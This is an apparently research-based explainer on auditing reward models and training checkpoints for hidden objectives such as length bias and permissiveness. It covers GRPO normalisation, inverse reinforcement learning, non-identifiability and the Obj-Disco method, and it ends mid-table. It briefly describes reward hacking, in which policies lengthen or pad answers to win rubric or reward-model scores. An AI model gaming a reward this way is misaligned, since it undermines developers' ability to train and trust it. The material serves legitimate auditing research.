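# Finding the hidden objectives in reward models and training checkpoints, and tracing them to preference data

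## What a hidden objective is and where an auditor can look for it

Developers usually finish training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and whatever produces the number the *reward signal*. The reward signal may be a second neural network, a language model prompted to grade answers, or a program that checks them. Developers often save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, during training.

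A *hidden objective* is a behaviour that a reward signal promotes although its developers neither stated nor intended it. Hidden objectives can arise because nobody specifies in full what the signal rewards. A developer who wants helpful answers collects examples of answers that people found helpful, and these examples also reflect whatever else those people liked. Many hidden objectives are matters of style, such as length or bold text, but some affect safety. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) found that training on one open-source reward model encouraged *permissiveness*, a readiness to discuss or help with harmful, illegal or unethical requests. An auditor can look for such behaviours at every stage from the finished policy's answers back to the data behind the reward.

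### From a choice to a score

*Preference data* are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. Answer length is a convenient first example because tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are easy to count. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three collections of preference data. WebGPT holds 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question sites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, in which a model was instructed to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. This mild preference for longer answers need not be a mistake, since a longer answer may well contain more information.

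A *reward model* is a network that learns from preference data to give a prompt and answer a single score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y+ and a rejected answer y−, training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

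Here r is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability. If the gap is 0, the model predicts an even split. It gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and about 88% if the gap is 2. With a gap of 1, the loss for the pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 otherwise.

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The loss also trains the reward model to score answers by any regularity in the choices. If a reward model could see only which of two WebGPT answers was longer, it would do best to score the longer one 0.23 higher, because σ(0.23) is about 0.557, the rate at which the longer answer was chosen.

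Reward models can follow length much more closely than a 55.7% lean would suggest. Within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and the WebGPT reward model's score. They traced this to training, during which the reward models stayed close to undecided on most pairs. The models' confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when the annotators had chosen the shorter one. The models seem to have learned largely from a few easy, length-biased examples.

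In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten commonly used reward models also scored detailed versions of GPT-4's answers highest, the originals lower, and concise versions lowest. The direction of the bias varies between models, however, so an auditor has to test the reward model at hand. In a test on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on the small DeBERTa network picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The larger Skywork-Qwen-8B did better when the correct answer was concise, picking it 84.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% when it was verbose. Other surface features are also worth testing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among those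 that can shift a score.

Some training replaces the reward model with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score answers against a written criterion. An auditor can read the criterion, but training on it may still have unexpected effects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against rubrics (checklists of what a good answer should contain or avoid) in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Success on items that required something to be present rose with length, while success on items that required something to be absent had almost no relation to it. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, but length plausibly explains the rise, because a longer answer has more chances to include what an item requires.

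A reward that a program computes by checking the answer is simpler still. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a policy a reward of 1 if its answer contained the correct final result of a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, regardless of the answer's length.

### From a score to a policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model. It makes the policy's token choices more likely when the reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. This difference is the *advantage*. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one step.

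Training on a reward model normally includes a *KL penalty* as well, a cost that keeps the policy close to the model from which training started. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) The policy then maximises

r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.04, an answer that has become 100 times likelier than it was at the start loses about 0.18 points. Developers want this restraint because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from. Where a program checks the answer, Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, on the argument that the check stays accurate however far the policy moves.

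When Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, its WebGPT answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. Language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated annotators may also have had a length bias.

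The KL penalty makes it harder to infer the reward from a policy's behaviour. When Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty's strength from 0.04 to 0.12 and kept the same reward model, the length of the WebGPT answers fell from 230 tokens to 120. An auditor who saw only the policy trained with the stronger penalty would find little sign of a length objective.

### How a bias of 0.04 can steer an update

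Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It does away with the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Because each answer is judged against others to the same prompt, developers often sample far more answers per prompt than PPO needs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 per question.

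Two hypothetical groups of four answers show the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In the first, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In the second, the answers are equally good, but the reward model scores them 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.04 because the last one is longer. The mean is 5.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the three tied answers and 1.73 for the longer one.

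Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.04 means the higher-scoring answer is predicted to be preferred 51% of the time. Yet the long answer receives a larger advantage than the clear winner of the other group, because the advantage does not depend on the size of the gap. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which changes little.) *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the general result: in a group of eight with seven equal rewards and one slightly higher, the highest gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a right answer among seven wrong ones. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this dampens the effect only when the gap is tiny compared with the constant.

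Experimental evidence supports this concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division in training on a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change had little effect with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics. The paper's explanation is that the division inflates random noise when the true differences between answers are small. The same formula applies to a systematic bias, which should do more harm than noise because it pushes the same way each time instead of partly cancelling out over many prompts.

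Some GRPO variants, such as Dr. GRPO from Liu and colleagues, omit the division. Without it, the advantages in the near-tied group shrink to 0.03 and −0.01, while the group with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0 keeps advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The division also matters when rewards are right-or-wrong. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups it changes the objective from p, the policy's success rate on a prompt, to 2 arcsin √p. An improvement on a prompt that the policy already solves 95% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the developers ran before drawing conclusions from small score differences.

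The formula also limits what training can pick up. If every answer in a group is equally long, length cannot explain any difference in their rewards, so the policy learns nothing about length from that group. A reward signal may favour a behaviour throughout training and have no effect if the policy never produces it.

### Promoting, doing and aiming

Three easily confused claims need different evidence: that the reward promotes long answers, that the policy writes them, and that the policy aims at them. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

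The reward promotes length if lengthening an answer, with everything else unchanged, raises its score. A correlation between length and score doesn't establish this, because the longer answers may simply be better. The natural test is a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs this test in both directions. It adds the suspected feature to the lower-scoring of two answers, which should raise that answer's score, then removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that answer's score.

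An auditor can establish by counting that the policy writes long answers, but the count doesn't show why. The policy may have written long answers before reward training began, which is why Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints across training instead of inspecting only the last one. The length may also come from the training algorithm. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the reward checked only the final result, yet wrong answers kept getting longer. The standard GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer is discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong 100-token answer. Dr. GRPO removes this division and one other, and it made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because it removes both at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though the arithmetic strongly suggests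 that this division is the cause.

In a middle case, training promotes a feature that the reward does not measure. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that under a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO strengthens any feature that is more frequent among successful than among failed answers to the same prompt. For example, if three of four right answers are long but only one of four wrong answers is, the update favours length, although the checker does not measure length and padding a wrong answer would earn nothing. The reward promotes length here only because length correlates with success, so a counterfactual pair differing only in length would show no effect.

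Singhal and colleagues showed that the data, reward model and policy can be only loosely connected. They balanced each dataset so that, at any given difference in length, longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, then trained again.

| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Length–score correlation | Correlation after balancing | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Tokens after PPO, balanced data |
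|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 100 | 230 | no figure |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 203 | 257 | 148 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 59 | 94 | 82 |

On RLCD, the length bias in the data was gone, but the reward model's scores still tracked length almost as closely as before. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make answers longer. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the instruction from it, and GRPO training on that score improved benchmark results without a corresponding increase in answer length.

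A policy has length as a goal, roughly, if it pursues length even where no training reward is in play and changes its methods when the usual ones fail. Neither a biased reward model nor a rising token count establishes this, because long answers could be a habit or serve another goal. A reward-seeking policy, for example, aims at a high score and writes at length only where it expects length to raise the score. A hidden objective in the sense used here is a property of the reward signal, so finding one does not establish what the policy's own goals are.

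### What the auditor holds

Which of these claims an auditor can test depends on access.

| What the auditor holds | Kind of method it makes possible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare the policy's answers with those of the starting model or another model; infer a reward that would explain them | Whether the reward caused the difference |
| Token probabilities | Measure which answers training made likelier, including answers that the policy rarely writes | How much of the shift comes from the algorithm or the KL penalty |
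| Reward scores | Score counterfactual pairs | Whether the policy took up the behaviour |
| Checkpoints | Follow each behaviour through training; together with reward scores, split the reward into named objectives | Behaviours that the policy never tried |
| Reward model weights | Find internal features with a sparse autoencoder; edit the model and score again | Whether a feature matters in actual training |
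| Preference data | Look for what the chosen answers share; rebalance or remove records and retrain | What a given reward model made of the data, until someone tests it |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations, or a text's embeddings (numerical representations), as a few active features that people can often describe in words. He et al. list its use inside reward models among recent ways to interpret those models.

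Some rows of the table are more useful in combination. Token probabilities are much more informative if the auditor also has those of the starting model, and Obj-Disco, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs both a series of checkpoints and a reward signal that it can query. A developer auditing its own model may hold everything in the table, while an outsider who queries a finished model usually has its outputs and possibly some token probabilities. What an auditor can inspect also depends on the kind of reward. A program-checked reward has source code instead of a reward model's weights, and it may have no preference data behind it.

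None of these records lists a model's true objectives, so if an audit of an ordinary reward model finds four, nobody can be certain whether there was a fifth. Researchers therefore test their methods on *planted objectives*, which they deliberately train into a model so that they can compare the auditor's findings with a known answer.

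## Recovering a reward from the trained model's outputs

In one idealised case, an auditor can calculate the reward almost exactly by comparing the trained policy with the model it started from. Real training runs differ from this case in several ways, and even when a run fits it perfectly, the auditor cannot recover some facts about the reward.

### A reward from two probabilities

Suppose that training with a KL penalty has run to completion, so that the policy strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty. For any one prompt, moving a little probability from one answer to another can then no longer improve the total. This is only true if the quantity

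r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

has the same value for every answer y. Otherwise, shifting probability towards the answers with a higher value would still bring a gain. If we write that shared value as β log Z(x), rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a training method based on this relation. DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two answers to the same prompt.

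Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the probability of one answer from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of another from 0.05 to 0.025. Tripling the first answer's probability contributes 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, to its reward, and halving the second's contributes 0.1 × log 0.5, or about −0.07. The first answer's reward is therefore about 0.18 higher, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it wins about 54% of comparisons between the two.

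An answer's probability under the trained policy is a poor guide to its reward. A third answer whose probability fell from 0.40 to 0.20 during training would still be the most common of the three, but its reward would equal the second answer's because both probabilities halved.

The calculation requires token probabilities from both models, because long answers hardly ever repeat word for word and an auditor cannot estimate their probabilities by counting. An auditor who has only the outputs can instead count how often a feature appears. If the share of bulleted answers to a prompt rises from 20% to 50%, the odds of a bulleted answer quadruple. With β at 0.1, the same formula gives bulleted answers a reward about 0.14 higher than the others, using an average that gives extra weight to high-scoring answers. The bullets may not cause that difference, since bulleted answers may also be longer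 or better organised.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Developers rarely train until the policy can't improve further. At the start of training every ratio is 1, so the formula assigns all answers to a prompt the same reward. A run that stops early will usually understate the differences between answers, and it can also rank them wrongly. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per answer, the initial push on an answer is proportional to its probability. If two answers earn the same above-average reward but the policy gives one of them 100 times as often, the initial push on that one is 100 times as strong, and it looks better in an early checkpoint. Clipping makes the errors in a short run worse by slowing the rise of the most strongly rewarded answers.

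An unknown β is a smaller problem, because it changes the size of the gaps between answers but not their order. If β was really 0.04, the gap in the example shrinks from 0.18 to 0.07. The formula does not apply when there is no KL penalty, as in the mathematics training of Liu and colleagues, because β is then 0. A reward that changed during the run is harder to deal with. If developers rewarded length for the first half and then penalised it, the final ratios might show no effect of length.

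None of these failures is visible in the result. Any policy is exactly optimal for the reward that the formula assigns to it, so the calculation returns plausible numbers even for a model never trained on a reward. DPO-trained models are the exception, because DPO fits the log-ratio itself to the preference data, so the log-ratio is the reward at every checkpoint.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

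Different rewards can produce the same behaviour even with a perfectly trained policy and unlimited data, a problem called *non-identifiability*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, adding three points to every answer to a medical question doesn't change the optimal policy. An auditor can still learn which answer to that question scores higher, but not whether refusing to answer it scores higher than telling a joke in response to a different prompt. Pooling log-ratios from many prompts therefore mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts.

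GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which hides the scale as well, because multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If developers apply the KL penalty outside that division, the 0.18 in the example is roughly 0.18 standard deviations of the rewards on that prompt. That is 0.18 points if the standard deviation is 1, but only about 0.002 points if the standard deviation is 0.01.

Some answers are never scored because the policy never samples them. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and training visits its prompt ten times and draws 64 answers each time, the chance that it is ever scored is about 0.06%. Its probability may still change, because training on other answers alters the whole network, but that change carries no information about the answer's own reward. This matters for an audit of permissiveness, because a starting model that almost always refuses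 a dangerous request will rarely produce a helpful reply that can be scored.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general theory of these ambiguities, extending partial results that go back to Ng and Russell (2000). It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see with infinite data. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of that data can separate them. This ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application.

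The remaining ambiguity depends on how the policy chooses actions. An observer of a perfectly optimal policy learns which actions are best but little about the rewards of the others. The observer learns much more if the policy's probability of choosing an action rises with the action's value according to a fixed formula. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the observer also knows how strongly value affects choice, the behaviour of this second kind of policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change that leave the behaviour the same. One redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. The other, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps.

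If we treat a whole answer as one action, potential shaping reduces to the constant per prompt that Rafailov and colleagues describe. If we treat each token as an action, potential shaping can also move reward between tokens, so the policy's behavior doesn't show which token earned it. For example, one reward might give three points for opening with "Sure", and another might give three points for whatever word follows that "Sure". Both give every answer the same total, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by watching the policy.

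A stronger KL penalty makes a hidden objective harder to see in a sample of outputs, as the length experiments of Singhal and colleagues showed. Tripling the penalty coefficient β cuts every log-ratio to a third, so an auditor who counts outputs needs roughly nine times as many samples to detect the same small difference in reward. But without any penalty, an optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring answers, and an auditor couldn't tell how much lower the others scored. The penalty therefore helps an auditor who knows β and has exact probabilities.

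Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing ambiguity by combining data from several environments. An auditor could apply this by examining several policies that developers trained on the same reward from different starting models, since each would produce some answers that the others never do. They also warn that when a reward may depend on what happens after an action, as in their study, a reward learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained wherever another environment responds differently. This is largely not a problem for single answers, because adding a word to a text works the same way everywhere. It is more serious for agents, whose tools and users may respond differently after release.

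### Learning a reward from pairs of outputs

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Traditional versions need a sum like Z(x), which, as *rePIRL* (2026) explains, is intractable for language models because of the enormous number of possible texts. One workaround is to train a policy alongside the reward and estimate the sum from its samples. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, instead learned from pairs of outputs. Their procedure had five steps:

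1. They trained a policy with PPO on a reward that they knew, the negative of a toxicity classifier's score, so that they could check the result later.
2. For each prompt, they took an output of the trained policy as the expert example (o+) and an output of the base model as the contrast (o−).
3. They passed both outputs through the base model, with its parameters frozen, to obtain its internal representation h(o) of each text.
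4. They added a linear reward head, R(o) = w·h(o) + b, and trained only the weights w and the constant b.
5. They adjusted these with an asymmetric loss. If x = R(o+) − R(o−), the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so an error costs twice as much as an equally large correct gap earns.

The main experiments used a higher penalty factor, 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, and set the minimum margins to the same values. Once the head ranks most pairs correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further. The size of the recovered reward therefore depends heavily on the settings and on when training stops.

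Joselowitz and colleagues chose a linear head so that people could read its weights as a list of what the model promotes or suppresses. But the head's inputs are the model's own representations, which have hundreds of unnamed coordinates, so an auditor learns little from a large weight on one of them. The weights could be read as intended if each input were a named feature, such as "contains a slur".

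The first test used 500 sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", half with toxic adjectives and half without. Before reinforcement learning, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model (a small open model built for research) produced 151 toxic adjectives in 500 attempts. Afterwards it produced none, and 499 of its 500 adjectives came from the non-toxic list. Three quarters of the sentences that the recovered reward assigned to the target class belonged there (a precision of 0.75), and it found nine tenths of that class (a recall of 0.90). On a balanced set this amounts to about 80% correct. Its Kendall tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.40. The original reward consisted of little more than two word lists and some random noise, and the method recovered its rough distinction but a much less exact ordering.

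The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, along with comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which people had labelled as toxic or not. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards.

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy given in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Accuracy implied by the appendix's test results | 74.6% | 84.6% |
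| Toxicity probability before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| After training on the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| After training on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

The abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 85%", which is lower than the main text's best figure but close to the appendix's. On 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the 410M reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the others, an average of 84.6%. The 70M reward correctly classified only 50% of the toxic comments and 99.2% of the others. The main text may describe a different version of each reward, since 60 epochs of training produced 60 versions. The appendix figures are safer to rely on because they break down the errors.

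### Recovering the reward or recognising toxicity

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the toxicity labels. An auditor wants to know how well the recovered reward matches the one used in training, and the results on that measure are weaker. The recovered 410M reward agreed with the true reward model on 72.0% of the test comments. In a failed run where PPO barely reduced the policy's toxicity, the recovered 70M reward classified every comment as non-toxic and still agreed with the true reward model on 64.2%.

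The recovered 410M reward and the true reward disagreed on 28% of the comments. In the appendix, the recovered reward was right and the true one wrong on 14.6% of all comments, which leaves 13.4% where the true reward was right and the recovered one wrong. The true reward's accuracy therefore comes to 83.4%, almost the same as the recovered reward's 84.6%. Good agreement with the labels is thus weak evidence that the true reward has been recovered. A recovered reward that corrects the true reward's mistakes would also hide the objectives that an audit is meant to find.

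In some counterfactual pairs, the recovered reward also responded differently from the true reward to the same edit. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed an insult from a short complaint, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the reward recovered from the 70M model only rose from 1.37 to 1.39. When they reworded a polite paragraph about deleting articles, the true reward hardly changed (5.21 to 5.28), but the reward recovered from the 410M model fell from 18.28 to 7.75. That drop is about two fifths of the average gap between its scores for non-toxic and toxic comments. An auditor who trusted the recovered reward might report a preference for certain phrasings that the true reward did not have.

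The bigger limitation is that the auditors knew what to look for. They chose a dataset labelled for toxicity, built pairs in which the trained model's output was the non-toxic one, and scored the result against toxicity labels. A language model's internal representations probably separate toxic from civil text already, so a linear head trained on such pairs could become a good toxicity classifier without capturing much about the reward used in training. The 410M model's results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning cut its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, yet its recovered reward matched the labels better than the 70M model's did, even though the 70M model's toxicity had nearly halved.

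The failed runs support the method. When PPO had failed to reduce toxicity, the recovered rewards sorted comments at or near chance, with accuracies of 50% for the 70M model and 58% for the 410M model. The method therefore seems to detect whether training changed a policy along a dimension the auditor chose. Joselowitz and colleagues recommend a similar use for closed models, with prompts selected to capture the property of interest. To find an objective nobody suspected, auditors need a method that also proposes candidate objectives, such as Obj-Disco. A fairer test of pairwise recovery would be to plant a second objective, such as a preference for long answers, without telling the auditors about it.

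Joselowitz and colleagues also saw non-identifiability in practice. Eight versions of the 70M reward classified comments about equally well but distributed their scores differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding civil text. The researchers regard this as a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for someone who wants a new reward to train on, but eight equally good candidates give an auditor reason to doubt what the original reward was.

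### A distribution over rewards

A Bayesian method makes this doubt explicit by assigning a probability to every candidate reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) again fits a linear reward on frozen features to paired outputs from a trained policy and its base model. It starts with a prior for each weight, a broad bell curve centred on zero. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability, under a candidate reward, that the trained policy's output is preferred in each pair. Combining the two produces a posterior concentrated on the weights that explain the pairs well. The posterior's width is meant to show how much remains ambiguous.

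Bou and colleagues processed the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log determinant of the posterior's covariance, a measure of its volume, fell to −897, compared with −196 after a single round. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 75.2% and 76.0%. They take the smaller volume as evidence that sequential updating reduces non-identifiability. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. The narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation, which received more optimisation steps over five rounds.

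The approximation is another reason for caution, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the trained policy's outputs are always more polite and longer than the base model's. A reward for politeness, a reward for length and a mixture of the two would then explain the pairs equally well. The exact posterior would include all three, but an approximation with independent weights cannot represent this trade-off and tends to be too narrow. It is therefore likely to understate ambiguity when an auditor most needs to know about it.

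The uncertainty estimates were useful for spotting unusual text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's score had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. In a linear model, however, the variance grows with that distance almost by construction, so the correlation is not independent evidence that the variance shows when the inferred objective is wrong.

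The paper's most informative check was to train the base model again on the inferred reward. With the first round's reward, the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This is a stronger test than scoring labelled sentences, because training pushes a policy towards whatever flaws the reward has. But it still tests only a dimension chosen in advance, so a reward that treated length or flattery differently from the true one could pass.

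### How far this has scaled

The largest model in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B. On toxicity, accuracy on pairs rose from 75.2% with the 1B model to 77.3% with the 8B model, and AUROC on single texts rose from 0.83 to 0.92. On helpfulness, which is less sharply defined, the larger model brought almost no improvement. Accuracy went from 72.5% to 72.9%, and AUROC stayed at 0.70. Bou and colleagues list the linear reward, the frozen features and the modest model sizes among their method's limitations.

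Other researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models for different purposes. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train models of up to 3 billion parameters, but they extracted rewards from example texts, so there was no original training reward to compare with. *X-KD* (2026) draws on Bayesian reward inference to transfer abilities from one language model to another. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more promising idea for auditors. Its method can choose the starting point of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. An auditor could likewise choose a next prompt on which the candidate rewards disagree.

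Auditors can study much larger models if they ask a narrower question. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) fits a model of polite human speech to commercial systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, using only their answers. In a typical test, a speaker tastes a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars and must choose among eight remarks. Fitting the speech model to many such choices gives a posterior over the weights of three goals: conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights as expected, which is some evidence that the inference works. However, the method cannot detect a fourth goal, because the speech model has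 no weight for it.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked open models of about 7 billion parameters through preference training, using combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model appeared to affect the weights more than the choice of preference data or training method, which is another reason to compare a finished policy with the model it started from.

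## Decomposing a reward from training checkpoints

In Obj-Disco, a method by Chen and colleagues, a language model reads answers from successive checkpoints and suggests objectives. The auditor can also look up each answer's reward, so the task is to explain known scores in a few plain phrases.

### The procedure

In Obj-Disco, an objective is a short phrase, such as "increase response length and verbosity", paired with a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer fits it. An LLM judge assigns the score. The method looks for a few objectives whose weighted sum comes close to the reward:

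R(x, y) ≈ b + w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y).

Here R is the reward, r₁ to rₖ are the judge's scores on k objectives, and linear regression chooses the weights w and the constant b. Whatever the sum fails to explain is the *residual*:

e(x, y) = R(x, y) − [b + w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)].

The total error, which Chen and colleagues call Obj-Error, is the root mean square of the residuals over answers from all T checkpoints:

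Obj-Error = √[(1/T) Σₜ E(e(x, y)²)], where y is an answer from checkpoint t.

Nobody can try every possible phrase, so Obj-Disco adds objectives one at a time. The idea comes from matching pursuit, a 1993 algorithm that approximates a signal by repeatedly adding the component that best explains what is left over. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random, collect every checkpoint's answer to each, and keep the 25 prompts with the largest average squared residual.
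2. Show these prompts, three at a time, to a proposer model (GPT-4o-mini in most experiments). The proposer sees the answers in training order, along with the objectives found so far, and suggests two new objectives of at most ten words each.
3. Score answers on each candidate with an LLM judge, also GPT-4o-mini. If a candidate has no scoring rubric yet, a language model first writes one, with examples of low-, medium- and high-scoring answers.
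4. Refit the weights with each candidate added, using every checkpoint except the last. Select the candidate that gives the lowest error on the last checkpoint.
5. Test whether the selected objective is interpretable and follows a predictable trend. Add it if it passes both tests, and otherwise start the next round without it.

Holding back the last checkpoint guards against overfitting, because weights fitted to earlier answers must also predict the rewards of later ones. The experiments used four or five checkpoints per run, 25 to 125 training steps apart, and the longest run had 500 steps. Chen and colleagues also require the weights to be positive, so if training reduces a behaviour, the objective has to be worded as a reduction, as in "reduce repetitive and looping text generation".

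The interpretability test is meant to check whether other evaluators would give similar scores based on the phrase. It compares the judge's scores on 50 random samples with the average scores of two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. An objective passes if the mean difference is at most 0.15. But GPT-4o-mini is also the judge, so half of that average is its own score. If GPT-4o-mini scores consistently, an objective can pass even when the two models differ by 0.30 on average, about three points on the judge's ten-point scale.

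For the trend test, Obj-Disco averages the objective's score at each checkpoint and predicts each average from the earlier ones, using a straight line, a logarithmic curve, a power law or an exponential approach to a ceiling. An objective passes if the mean squared error is at most 0.12, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores will seldom move that far between checkpoints, so this test probably rejects few objectives, and most of the selection happens in the regression.

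### An invented example

Suppose an auditor has two prompts, P and Q, and for each, one answer from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint. The proposer's candidates are "give more detail" and "flatter the user". The numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, the fit uses all four answers instead of holding back the late ones.

| Answer | Reward | Detail score | Flattery score | Prediction from detail | Residual | Prediction from both |
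|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, early | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P, late | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Q, early | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
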